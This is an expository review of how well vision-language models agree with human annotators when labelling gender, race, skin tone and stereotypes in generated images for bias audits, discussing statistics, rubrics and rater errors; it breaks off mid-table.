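The study by Barve and colleagues used two reviewers, fewer than the recommended minimum. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version of their test for a single trusted expert, which compares how well the model and non-experts match the expert's labels. But a model can pass simply because the non-experts label poorly.

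### What a pass can hide

Whether a model passes the test depends on the panel. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on 13 VLMs that labelled phrases in sentences as figurative or literal. No model passed against a panel of three people who knew the study's design and had experience with the task. Against three people who had only the written guidelines, two models passed at a slack of 0.15 and seven at 0.2. The panels labelled different sentences, which may explain part of the difference. Adding an irrelevant image changed about 20% of the models' labels, but average agreement with the human majority stayed at about 54% because the gains and losses cancelled out.

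Rare labels are a problem for this test as well. Calderon and colleagues give an example in which experts gave the top score to 89% of the items, and concede that a model that always gave the top score would pass. Suppose that three experts agree perfectly on 200 images and find a stereotype in 14% of them. A rater that always answers "absent" ties with each expert on 86% of the images and loses on the rest, which puts it 14 points behind. With 200 images, that gap is significantly smaller than the slack of 0.2 (20 points), so the rater passes even though it never finds a stereotype.

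To correct for the imbalance between labels, the paper weights each image by the inverse frequency of its majority label, so that images with a stereotype and images without one count equally in total. This weighting reduces precision. If 14 images out of 100 contain a stereotype, the weighted sample is only as informative as about 48 equally weighted images. An auditor who expects few stereotypes needs either more images or a sample with extra images that seem likely to contain one.

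*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, deals with this problem differently. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may raise disagreement (1 − α) by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, the alpha with the model included must be reliably above 0.56. The rater that always answers "absent" fails this test, because replacing one of the three perfectly consistent experts with it would lower alpha from 1 to 0.45. The same people also don't have to label every item, so the test is practical when each person labels only a few images.

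The team tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. One set of photographs had known correct labels, so the team could compare the test results with the models' true accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

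But a pass means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass against a mixed panel but fail against one group within it. On a dataset of safety ratings for conversations, four models passed against all the raters pooled together, but three of them failed against Latinx raters alone. This matters for stereotype judgements because the people a stereotype describes may notice things that others miss.

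Neither version of the test can detect errors that the model shares with the panel. If three experts and the model all label a CEO as a man when the face is hidden, they agree perfectly and the model passes.

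## How well do models agree with people about who is in the picture?

Rater models match people most closely on attribute labels, because the evidence is usually visible and the rubric offers only a few answers. Agreement is nearly perfect for gender but lower for race, age and skin tone, which people also disagree about.

### Gender

To check the labels in the Aymara evaluation, Contreras had one person label a stratified random sample of 140 of the 965 images. The human labeler and the rater model agreed on 135 of them, or 96% (95% confidence interval 92–98%), with a kappa of 0.92. The disagreements were mostly about people with ambiguous cues, such as an obscured face, where the labeler guessed more often than the model did.

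The only labels were "man" and "not a man". A figure of unclear gender counted as "not a man", so the audit may slightly understate the share of men. If all five disputed images showed men, the error in the sample would be 3.6 percentage points. The share of men ranged from 46.7% to 73.3% between generators, a gap far too wide for errors of this size to explain. However, only one person did the check, and Contreras works for the company that makes the rating tool.

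### The ContextBias check

Kolli and colleagues checked a much longer list of labels. They used ten images for each combination of ten occupations, three types of scene and four generators, for a total of 1,200 images in 120 sets. Three student annotators answered 23 questions about each set. For each question, they chose the dominant label, such as "male", and used a slider to show how many of the ten images it fitted. The mean kappa among the annotators was 0.912, and the kappa between their consensus and the automated pipeline was 0.822.

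These figures are weaker evidence of agreement on single images than they appear. If nine of the ten bartenders in a set are men, the rater model can mislabel three of them and the dominant label will still be "male". The kappas also appear to pool all the questions. Raw agreement between the pipeline and the consensus was 0.826, barely higher than the kappa, which implies that chance agreement was only about 2%. On a question with three answers (female, male or unknown), two raters with similar label frequencies would agree by chance at least a third of the time. Pooling can raise kappa considerably, as the earlier example with gender and gestures showed.

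Kolli and colleagues report the results of the human check only as a total, but their second test breaks results down by attribute. They wrote 220 prompts that state an attribute, such as "a photo of a male bartender", and generated ten images per prompt with each generator. The table gives the percentage of images for which GPT-5-mini's label matched the prompt.

| Attribute | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
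|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Hair colour | 100 | 100 | 88.6 | 100 |
| Body type | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Age range | 80 | 100 | 65 | 75 |
| Eyewear present | 83.2 | 95.5 | 60 | 83.3 |
| Skin tone | 72.5 | 73.3 | 50 | 100 |

The same model labelled all the images, so the wide range for skin tone must come largely from the generators. FLUX.1 may have ignored the requested tone, or lit the person so that it looked different, and both would count as labelling errors. The test is too easy in another respect, because the team chose attributes that were already dominant for each occupation. The prompts pair "male" with bartenders and "female" with flight attendants, so a model that guessed gender from the job alone would do well on such pairs.

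The choice of rater matters even for something as visible as glasses. *EquiSteer* (2026) presents a method for making generated people more varied. In images made without the method, BLIP, a question-answering model, detected glasses on 88% of the doctors that Stable Diffusion XL drew, while CLIP detected them on 10%. For body type, the method's measured reduction in imbalance on that generator rose from 31% to 62% when GPT-4o replaced CLIP as the rater. On a second generator it hardly changed (41% and 42%).

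### Race and age

In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two people and GPT-4o labelled 1,200 portraits. Half came from an ordinary generator, and half from a version altered to reduce one bias in each occupation. The people saw the images in random order, without knowing which version had produced them.

| Images | Attribute | Person 1 and person 2 | GPT-4o and person 1 | GPT-4o and person 2 |
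|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, original | Gender | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Nurses, altered | Gender | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Firefighters, original | Race | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Firefighters, altered | Race | 74% | 63% | 59% |
| CEOs, original | Age | 50% | 24% | 67% |
| CEOs, altered | Age | 83% | 80% | 95% |

Agreement on race was high for the original firefighters partly because the two people labelled 88.5% of them white. They labelled most of the altered firefighters Black or Indian. This change in the mix of labels doesn't explain the whole drop in agreement, because the kappa between the two people, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell from roughly 0.81 to 0.57. The paper suggests that the altered generator mixed features of several groups in one face. GPT-4o's agreement fell further than the people's did, so it was least reliable on the images that were supposed to show an improvement.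 A before-and-after comparison based on its labels would mix changes in the pictures with changes in its labelling errors.

Agreement on age was probably low because the raters drew the line between "middle-age" and "elderly" in different places. Nearly all the original CEOs got one of those two labels, and the rubric set no age limits. The paper concludes that a model like GPT-4o can be a viable rater, citing its average agreement of 88% with the second person on the original images, but its average agreement with the first person was 73%.

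Extra training can teach a model a rubric's category boundaries. Luo and colleagues tested several models on 1,000 generated images that ten trained annotators had labelled. A small open model, InternVL, was right about sex in every image, race in 74% and age in 82%. After training on about 195,000 labelled photographs of faces, it was right about race in 98.6% and age in 95.2%. People rarely agree with each other this much about race, so the test images were probably clear examples of the four races in the rubric.

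People usually agree less about race than about gender. Among the four annotators in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, kappa was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), the people who coded videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 agreed on the gender of every figure, but their kappa for race was 0.53. The paper attributes the low kappa to the many ethnically ambiguous figures and leaves race out of its analysis. Newer rater models may come closer to human labels than GPT-4o did, but when two people label a figure differently, a model can't agree with both.

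### Ethnicity

Some categories can't be determined from appearance. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash label portraits as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. The prompts asked for one person facing the camera in the style of an ID photo, so the images were about as easy to label as they could be. On a random sample of 300, kappa was 0.786 between two members of the team and averaged 0.715 between Gemini and a team member.

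For the Hispanic category alone, kappa was 0.463. Gemini often chose "Hispanic" for people the team members considered White, and the two team members also disagreed with each other. Hispanic people can have any skin colour or facial features, so a better model would not solve this problem.

Luo and colleagues left out the Latino category because they thought a rater could only recognise it by relying on stereotypes. This avoids unreliable labels, but it also prevents their audit from detecting a generator that never draws Latinos. Mucher and colleagues kept the category because it is important in the United States, and warn that its results are unreliable. Their choice seems better for an American audit, as long as the warning appears next to the numbers.

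### Skin tone

The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten tones, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) compared three models on 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied poses and lighting. Each model went through the photographs three times, answering with a number from the scale shown beside each one. Sixty volunteers, recruited through QR codes on a university campus, labelled 108 photographs each in a web survey. The table compares the answers with the dataset's own labels, grouping the tones into light (1–3), fair (4–6) and dark (7–10).

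| Rater | Average error (steps) | Correct band | Kappa for bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 81% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.35 | 71% | 0.57 |
| Best volunteer | 1.20 | 72% | 0.60 |
| Average volunteer | 1.46 | 59% | 0.34 |

Maurya and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini as their rater because it had the smallest error and the highest agreement. It outperformed volunteers in a web survey, but it may not outperform trained annotators. The photographs show only 19 people, so the results are less certain than the number of images suggests. GPT-4o-mini's results exclude about a quarter of its attempts, which ended in refusals or unusable answers.

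Even trained people find it hard to apply the ten-tone skin scale consistently. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators given a ten-page protocol and reference photographs in different lighting chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, though they were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was still 0.935, because the sample contained 100 people for each of the ten tones, and one step is small compared with that spread. Generated portraits often cover a narrower range of tones, where the same disagreements would give a lower alpha.

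Lighting causes much of the difficulty. Matias and colleagues report that a person with tone 10 can look like a 3 under intense light. Measuring pixel colour doesn't avoid the problem. Mucher and colleagues used a program that finds the visible skin and averages its colour, and they list lighting and shadows as sources of error.

An imprecise rater can still detect a large difference between groups. GPT-5-mini labelled 2,515 generated portraits for Maurya and colleagues, and its skin tone ratings for people "from a low income family" were 0.8 to 1.6 steps darker on average than for people from a high-income one, depending on the generator. The model's typical error is about 0.9 steps, but random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits. Errors that depend on income would not cancel out. They could arise if a generator put poorer people in dimmer light, or if worn clothes led the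 rater to label skin as darker. Prompts that also asked for a plain background and a neutral expression still produced differences of 0.6 to 1.5 steps, which makes dimmer light a less likely explanation. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the rater on photographs and not on generated faces.

### Hidden faces and groups

When a face is hidden, the result depends on the rubric as well as the rater. Suppose a set of 100 CEO images shows 60 people who are clearly men, 20 who are clearly women and 20 seen from behind, and the rater labels every visible face correctly. Contreras's labels would give 60% men. Kolli and colleagues allow "unknown" and leave those images out of their frequencies, which would give 75%. Luo and colleagues have the model try again after an "unknown" and discard the image if it keeps failing. If the model eventually labelled all 20 hidden faces "man", the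 result would be 80%.

When a picture shows several people, a study needs a rule for whom to label. Contreras asks only about the person doing the job, and Luo and colleagues' annotators labelled only the primary subject. Kolli and colleagues' model describes every clearly visible person, so for a picture of a female doctor examining a male patient, it would also record the patient's gender. Luo and colleagues concede that automated labels cannot replace expert judgement when a picture is ambiguous or shows several people.

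### Perceived and actual identity

Many researchers hold that labeling a picture cannot establish someone's gender or race. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) calls establishing them this way "inherently impossible" and limits its labels to perceived gender and race. *StylisticBias* (2026) likewise treats gender, ethnicity and body type as perceived attributes, not objective facts.

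The objection applies even to generated people, who have no identity of their own. Luo and colleagues use only "male" and "female" because they see no reliable way to recognise non-binary people by sight, so their audit can't show whether a generator leaves such people out. Perceived labels also depend on conventions. A rater who labels a nurse a woman because of long hair and make-up relies on the kind of association that the audit is supposed to measure.

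The main reply is that audiences respond to what they perceive. Mucher and colleagues describe a schoolgirl who repeatedly asks for a picture of a lawyer and gets a white man each time. She can conclude that lawyers don't look like her without knowing how any of these men would identify. Mucher and colleagues also cite research in which exposure to biased AI output increased people's implicit bias.

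This is a good reason to measure perception, but it makes the choice of human raters more important. Kolli and colleagues note that perceptions vary between individuals, cultures, times and places. Agreement between two members of an American research team is weak evidence of how viewers in Brazil would label the same faces.

### How to word the results

An audit report should present its results as labels assigned by a named rater. "GPT-5-mini labelled 69 of the 100 images as showing a man" is accurate, while "the generator drew 69 men" omits the fact that a rater assigned the labels. Mucher and colleagues write "Black-classified images" for this reason. The report should also list the labels the rater could choose from.

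Comparisons with population statistics need particular care because people state their own race and ethnicity in a census, while a rater goes by appearance. Suppose 20% of a city's residents identify as Hispanic, and viewers would recognise 60% of those residents as Hispanic from a portrait. If a generator's portraits perfectly represented the city's residents, and viewers never mistook anyone else for Hispanic, they would label 12% of the portraits Hispanic. The audit would show a shortfall of 8 percentage points, caused entirely by comparing perceived with stated identity.

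The wording should also be no more precise than the labels. Trained people often differ by one step on the Monk scale, so "the portraits from low-income prompts had darker skin on average" is a safer claim than "this portrait shows tone 6".

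## How well do models agree with people about whether a picture is stereotyped?

The mover in the earlier example is easy to recognise as a man, but a rater judging stereotypes also has to decide whether his muscles, stained shirt and grimace express a stereotype of movers, and how strongly. In a 2026 study, two rater models judged stereotypes about as well as a single person when they involved race, gender, profession or age, and less well on other types. In another study, a newer model misjudged which person in a picture had been given the stereotypical role so often that the researchers labelled all the images by hand.

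### Twelve people and two models

Dai and colleagues drew 100 scenes at random from the 1,831 in their benchmark and took three images of each, one each from the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype prompts. Twelve student volunteers from their research group saw the recorded stereotype and its opposite, such as "man" and "woman" for a mover, and said whether the recorded stereotype really exists in society. They answered "yes" 76% of the time, "unsure" 17% and "no" 7%. They then scored the three images from 0 to 5, in random order and without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They used the same descriptions of each score that the rater models received.

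The volunteers gave the stereotype images 3.78 on average, the neutral images 3.17 and the anti-stereotype images 1.60. Their mean score for each image correlated at 0.76 with Qwen3-VL's scores and 0.78 with Gemma-4's. The average correlation between pairs of volunteers was lower, at 0.65.

It would be wrong to conclude that the models agree with people better than people agree with each other. The models' scores were compared with the mean of twelve people, which is much less noisy than one person's scores. A fair comparison needs the correlation between one person and the mean of the others. If every pair of people has the same correlation r, and everyone's scores vary equally, one person's correlation with the mean of k others is

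R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.65 and k = 11, R is 0.79, so the models' correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 are about what one would expect from one more volunteer. Applying the same formula in reverse gives the two models correlations of about 0.62 and 0.64 with a typical single volunteer, compared with 0.65 between volunteers.

The level of human agreement that models are compared with depends on who is on the panel. Dai and colleagues excluded a thirteenth volunteer, whose average correlation with the others was about 0.3, below their preset threshold of 0.40. Including this person would have lowered the average correlation between pairs of people to about 0.59 and made the models look better by comparison.

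All of these correlations are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary audit. A third of the images came from prompts that asked for the opposite of the stereotype, so a rater could do fairly well just by noticing whether a mover was a man or a woman. Audits that use only neutral prompts produce less varied images, which usually lowers correlations for both people and models.

The choice of scenes may have favoured Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. Every scene in the benchmark had a positive lean under at least one of them, so the volunteers never saw scenes in which both models had missed a stereotypical default. InternVL3, which wasn't used to choose the scenes, correlated at 0.46 with the human mean on the same 300 images. It is also smaller, so its lower correlation doesn't show how much the selection helped the other two.

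### Agreement by type of stereotype

For race, gender, profession and age together, both models' ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the human mean. The formula gives 0.80 for one volunteer on these types, so the models agreed with the mean slightly better than a typical person would. For the remaining types, the correlation was 0.51 for Qwen3-VL and 0.60 for Gemma-4, compared with an estimated 0.76 or so for one volunteer. The drop is statistically significant for both models, even when each scene counts as a single observation (p = 0.008 and p = 0.03).

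The table shows the types with at least four scenes. The figures for one person come from the formula and the average correlation between pairs of volunteers.

| Type | Scenes | One person (expected) | Qwen3-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 23 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Race | 21 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Profession | 28 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Age | 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Religion | 6 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
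| Race or colour | 6 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Socioeconomic status | 6 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Race appears twice because the stereotypes come from two older text datasets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which define it differently. Dai and colleagues left "race or colour" out of the high-correlation group because its results changed under a different rater model. Including it would probably have lowered the 0.84 correlation slightly.

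Dai and colleagues partly attribute the weaker results for some types to people also disagreeing about them. Krippendorff's alpha among the volunteers fell from 0.65 for gender to 0.37 for disability. But that can't explain the result for religion. The volunteers' scores for religion had an average pairwise correlation of 0.71, higher than for race or profession, yet both models did much worse than a single volunteer. (Alpha for religion was only 0.46, which suggests that the volunteers ranked the images similarly but some gave consistently higher scores.) For socioeconomic status, the volunteers agreed less, and Gemma-4 did about as well as one of them. With six scenes per type, these differences are only suggestive.

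On average, each model's score differed from the human mean by nearly one point on the 0–5 scale, a gap that a correlation doesn't measure. Qwen3-VL's average difference was 0.74 points for gender and about 1.5 for religion and socioeconomic status.

### When the model reverses the order

Qwen3-VL ordered the stereotype and anti-stereotype images the opposite way from the volunteers in 12 of the 100 scenes (95% confidence interval about 7–20%). Gemma-4 did so in 16 (about 10–24%).

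These errors matter more than a score that is one point too high. Suppose an auditor tests a method for reducing bias, and it changes a picture from the stereotype to its opposite. If the rater model reverses the order of the two pictures, the stereotype score goes up and the method appears to have made the picture worse. In an average over many scenes, these reversals make real improvements look smaller, and a report on a single scene could have the wrong sign.

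The lean measure described earlier is less vulnerable to reversed scores because it uses only the distances between scores. Suppose the neutral image looks like the stereotype image, and the model wrongly gives both of them a 1 and the anti-stereotype image a 4. The lean is |1 − 4| − |1 − 1| = 3, which correctly places the neutral image with the stereotype. An auditor who uses raw scores can check for reversals by generating a few images from prompts that explicitly describe the stereotype or the anti-stereotype, then checking that the scores are in the right order.

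### Which stereotypes can one picture show?

A rater can't judge a stereotype about sexual orientation if nothing in the picture indicates anyone's orientation. For example, one scene in the benchmark is "A man painting on a canvas in an art studio", with "gay" as the stereotypical attribute and "straight" as its opposite, but a picture of a man at an easel fits both.

Dai and colleagues tested for this problem with their label-blind question, in which the rater model picks one of two attributes or "neither". They call an attribute contrast recoverable if the generator can draw it and the rater can recognise it. There are two checks:

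1. The generator draws both explicit prompts, such as "a gay man painting" and "a straight man painting", from the same random seed. The pair passes if the rater model assigns the requested attribute to both images.
2. The rater model labels the images from the neutral prompts. If it can usually read the attribute from an image, it should rarely answer "neither".

The generator was Qwen-Image, and two rater models answered the questions.

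| Type | Both images correct: Qwen3-VL | Both images correct: GPT-5.4 | "Neither" on neutral images: Qwen3-VL | "Neither" on neutral images: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 57% | 49% | 39% | 51% |
| Gender | 53% | 44% | 27% | 44% |
| Race or colour | 44% | 18% | 50% | 77% |
| Profession | 41% | 32% | 34% | 56% |
| Physical appearance | 36% | 41% | 38% | 41% |
| Race | 35% | 27% | 52% | 67% |
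| Religion | 20% | 15% | 55% | 69% |
| Socioeconomic status | 12% | 5% | 72% | 83% |
| Sexual orientation | 8% | 5% | 91% | 95% |
| Nationality | 7% | 4% | 86% | 93% |
| Disability | 6% | 4% | 87% | 96% |

The last four types fail both checks under both models, and Dai and colleagues treat the 151 scenes of these types only as diagnostic cases. The boundary between passing and failing is not sharp. Religion passes, but the rater models recognised both sides in only 15–20% of pairs, and the result for "race or colour" depends heavily on the rater.

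The 0–5 scores show a similar pattern. For race, gender, profession and age, the average scores of stereotype and anti-stereotype images were at least two standard deviations apart. The gap was about one standard deviation for sexual orientation and 0.7 for disability.

An attribute can get a low figure in the first check even when it is easy to see. Gender is among the easiest things to label in a picture, yet the rater models recognised both sides in only about half of the pairs, partly because Qwen-Image sometimes fails to draw the requested gender, as with the woman mover. The check can't distinguish a generator that fails to draw an attribute from a rater that fails to recognise it, so another generator might produce different results.

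Attributes that have no natural appearance pose a harder problem. The rater can tell that a man in a picture is autistic only by relying on a stereotyped cue, such as the headphones that Park and colleagues found. A rater that became better at recognising autism in generated pictures might just have learned more of the generators' stereotypes.

Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, grouped 119,680 images from 17 generators by appearance and used CLIP to measure how well each group matched a prompt that mentioned disability. The groups with wheelchairs or blindfolds matched best. Images of deaf and mute people were sometimes hard to distinguish from images of people with no impairment. A method that scores images by how visibly they match "disabled person" therefore gives higher scores to images with stereotypical props.

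Naming the group in the prompt means the rater doesn't have to identify it from the picture. Lichtenberg and colleagues did this with prompts such as "Photo of a disabled person reading a book". The rater can then answer questions about how the picture depicts the group, such as whether the person looks old or sad, or uses a wheelchair. This method tests how a generator portrays disabled people when asked to, but not how often it includes them by default.

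Another solution is to leave out the less visible groups, but this can exclude a large part of the subject. Lichtenberg and colleagues left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are harder to see. According to the figures they cite, cognitive impairments are the most common kind among American adults, at 13.8%, compared with 12.2% for mobility impairments. Park and colleagues dropped five categories that were hard to show or available in only one language, including sexual orientation, political orientation and educational background.

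Like skew, some stereotypes become visible only in a set of pictures. For *CulturalFrames*, people from ten countries rated images of their own culture and marked 10–16% of them as stereotyped, depending on the generator. Each generator produced only one image per prompt. The paper acknowledges that this made stereotypes hard to identify, because the raters couldn't see whether the same features recurred.

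### Photos, storyboards and comics

Even when the people in a picture are easy to identify, the stereotype may lie in what happens to them. In August 2026, Park and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST studied this with prompts that describe two people but don't say which of them has a certain trait. In one prompt, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab with an app, and one of them is struggling with it. An image counts as biased if it shows the grandfather struggling, counter-biased if it shows the grandson struggling, and neutral if it doesn't make clear who is struggling.

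The team used 70 English and 70 Korean prompts about age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and nationality, religion, and socioeconomic status. Six generators turned each prompt into a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. Four were proprietary (GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro) and two were open (FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL).

Park and colleagues also tried Gemini 3.5 Flash as a rater. It received the image, a question about who had the trait, and three possible answers. Its answers matched the human labels on 69.5% of the images from proprietary generators and 92.7% of those from open ones. The researchers decided that 69.5% was too low and used their own labels for the main results.

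The higher figure is no more reassuring, because about 93.6% of the open generators' images were neutral, and a rater that always answered "neutral" would have been more accurate than Gemini. Gemini was no more accurate than such a rater in any of the 12 combinations of open generator, format and language. In all six Korean combinations, their accuracies were exactly equal, as they would be if Gemini had answered "neutral" every time.

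How well the models do compared with a constant answer varies widely across the proprietary generators. The table gives the average over the four generators and the lowest and highest results for any single generator.

| Format | Language | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Range | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | English | 64% | 53–77% | 66% |
| Photo | Korean | 70% | 62–77% | 59% |
| Storyboard | English | 58% | 51–64% | 36% |
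| Storyboard | Korean | 73% | 70–75% | 39% |
| Comic | English | 75% | 72–78% | 17% |
| Comic | Korean | 77% | 70–87% | 19% |

Gemini did best on comics, in both accuracy and its advantage over the constant answer. This is probably because comics can state the story in speech bubbles and captions, so the rater can partly read the answer, while a photo may contain only a frown or a hand on a phone. On English photos, which are closest to what most audits use, Gemini did slightly worse than a rater that never looked at the picture.

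The instructions may have contributed to this, because they told Gemini to choose "Cannot be determined" only if the image gave no visual clue at all. About two-thirds of the English photos were neutral, but many of them may have contained a small clue that a model could take as an answer. A less restrictive instruction might have raised the accuracy on photos, though it could also have led Gemini to miss subtle stereotypes.

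Ambiguity in the task is a less convincing explanation for Gemini's disagreements with the researchers, because the researchers hardly ever disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.98 in a pilot with 390 images, after which a single author labelled each image. The labellers had designed the study together, so outsiders might agree with them less often. Even so, a kappa this high means that people can answer the question consistently, and that most of Gemini's disagreements were probably errors.

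The manual labels mattered for the study's main finding. Among images from the proprietary generators, 25.9% of photos were biased, and the share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Gemini mislabeled about 36% of English photos and 25% of English comics. If the study had used Gemini's labels, a difference between formats could have come from the images or from the change in error rate, and Gemini's overall accuracy of 69.5% would not have shown which.

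### Does a narrower question help?

People can agree very closely about stereotypes when the question is specific. The four annotators in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* decided whether each picture of an athlete, CEO, nurse, software engineer or teacher matched a known stereotype of that occupation. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.88, higher than for race. Dai and colleagues' volunteers had an alpha of 0.57 on the 0–5 scale. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but a yes-or-no question about five familiar jobs gives raters much less to disagree about than a six-point scale for all kinds of scenes.

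Similar evidence for a newer rater model comes from a task that doesn't involve stereotypes. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5 labelled 1,118 test images for over-realisation, an error in which a generator overdoes part of a prompt. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.83 for whether a particular target appeared in the image, 0.70 for whether the image was over-realised or correct, and 0.58 for the full set of four outcomes. The model agreed with people less about what a picture meant than about what was in it, as one would expect from the difference between attribute labels and stereotype judgements.

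Breaking up the question also helped. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to choose one of the four outcomes directly, kappa was 0.46. They then switched to a sequence of narrower questions and revised the wording against a development set, where kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.68. Kappa was 0.54 on test images whose prompts were not in that set, so some of the improvement was specific to the prompts used for tuning. An auditor could split up a stereotype rubric in the same way, for example by asking first who is struggling with the phone and then whether this matches the stereotype, but would need new prompts for the final check.

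Better instructions had a smaller effect in *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tested a GPT-4o-based method for scoring how well images fitted culturally specific prompts. The method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.30 with human ratings, compared with 0.38 between people. Giving GPT-4o the guidelines written for the human raters raised its correlation to 0.32. The guidelines also raised the average match between GPT-4o's explanations and the problems people had described, from 2.19 to 2.37 out of 5.

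Telling a model to avoid stereotypes doesn't ensure that it will recognise them. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL pick the best of three or four *CulturalFrames* images for each of 300 prompts. Seo told the model to avoid unsupported stereotypes and not to reward cultural symbols just for being numerous or recognisable. People had marked its picks as stereotyped slightly more often than random picks from the same candidates. The increase was no longer detectable when Seo combined the model's choices over three orders of presentation, or used a model with 8 billion parameters.

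## Why do models see cues that are not there and miss ones that are?

In the human check by Dai and colleagues, volunteers and models gave two of the pictures nearly opposite scores on a scale from 0 to 5. One picture came from the prompt "A woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall", which deliberately contradicts a gender stereotype. The volunteers gave it 0.42 on average, while Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 both gave it 4. The other came from a neutral prompt, "A person driving a golf cart to help someone on a resort path". The volunteers gave it 4.25 for a racial stereotype, while Qwen3-VL gave it 0.

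### Three kinds of error

According to Dai and colleagues, both models treated the trophies as a strongly masculine cue. The trophies are in the picture, so this is an interpretation error, in which a model identifies the content correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The rubric may have contributed, because it required the models to consider objects and settings as well as people but had no rule for a picture in which the objects fit the stereotype and the person contradicts it.

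The error on the golf-cart picture looks like an omission, in which the model fails to report a relevant cue. Dai and colleagues think the volunteers noticed the racial cue in a scene of resort staff at work and Qwen3-VL missed it. The score of 0 can't prove this, because Qwen3-VL may have recognised the driver's race and job but treated them as irrelevant to the stereotype, which would be another interpretation error. An auditor could check which error occurred by asking the model about the driver's apparent race and job before asking for the score.

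A model makes a grounding error when it reports something that isn't in the picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced one piece on chessboards set up for the start of a game, then had five models count the pieces. The models were right only 26% of the time on average. A model that counts a full set when a pawn is missing is reporting a pawn that isn't there. The equivalent error in a bias audit would be reporting a stethoscope in every picture of a doctor, even when there isn't one.

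Invented cues usually raise a stereotype score and omissions usually lower it, while interpretation errors can do either. The errors also need different remedies. A clearer rubric might stop a model from counting trophies as evidence of a man, but it won't help much if the model never detected the driver of the golf cart.

### Checking the evidence before the conclusion

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that checks separately whether a cue is visible and what it means. The paper's benchmark, VisionValueBench, measures the cultural values that generated images express. Rating these values is similar to judging stereotypes, because the rater has to infer something abstract from how people in a picture behave.

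The benchmark uses six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures, each with two opposite orientations. Where power distance is high, for example, people accept unequal authority, and where it is low, people with less authority still have a say. The prompt "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom" doesn't specify either orientation, so a generator might draw students with their hands up, waiting for permission to speak, or a teacher leaning in to listen to one of them.

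Three rater models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3) label each image in four steps:

1. **Propose.** Each model lists details that would support an orientation and explains the connection.
2. **Pool.** The researchers combine the three lists, merge identical entries and remove the names of the models that proposed them.
3. **Verify.** Each model describes the image, then goes through the pooled list. It accepts an entry only if the detail is in the image and supports the orientation under written criteria.
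4. **Vote.** An orientation counts as supported if at least two of the three models accepted some evidence for it.

The criteria list some cues that are not enough by themselves. Friendliness alone doesn't show low power distance, and following instructions alone doesn't show high power distance. The error with the trophies might not have happened if the criteria had included a similar rule that masculine objects alone don't make a picture of a woman fit a stereotype about men.

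The procedure has two variants. In the anticipated variant, the models write their lists from the scenario alone, and the researchers reuse the lists for every image of that scenario. This takes less computation, but the models can't accept a cue that none of them anticipated. In the image-based variant, the models write new lists for each image and can add evidence that the lists missed during verification.

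### Mostly omissions

Five students from the team's laboratory checked 20 images. They accepted or rejected each proposed piece of evidence without knowing what the models had decided, and they could add their own. An orientation counted as supported if at least three of the five found evidence for it. With 12 orientations per image, this produced 240 labels. The students reviewed the two variants' lists separately, so the same images have two sets of human labels.

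The table's last column compares the image-based variant with the human labels from the other variant's lists. Its counts follow from the published totals and agreement rates.

| | Anticipated variant, own human labels | Image-based variant, own human labels | Image-based variant, human labels from anticipated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported according to people | 73 | 97 | 73 |
| Also supported by the models | 19 | 52 | 43 |
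| Missed by the models | 54 | 45 | 30 |
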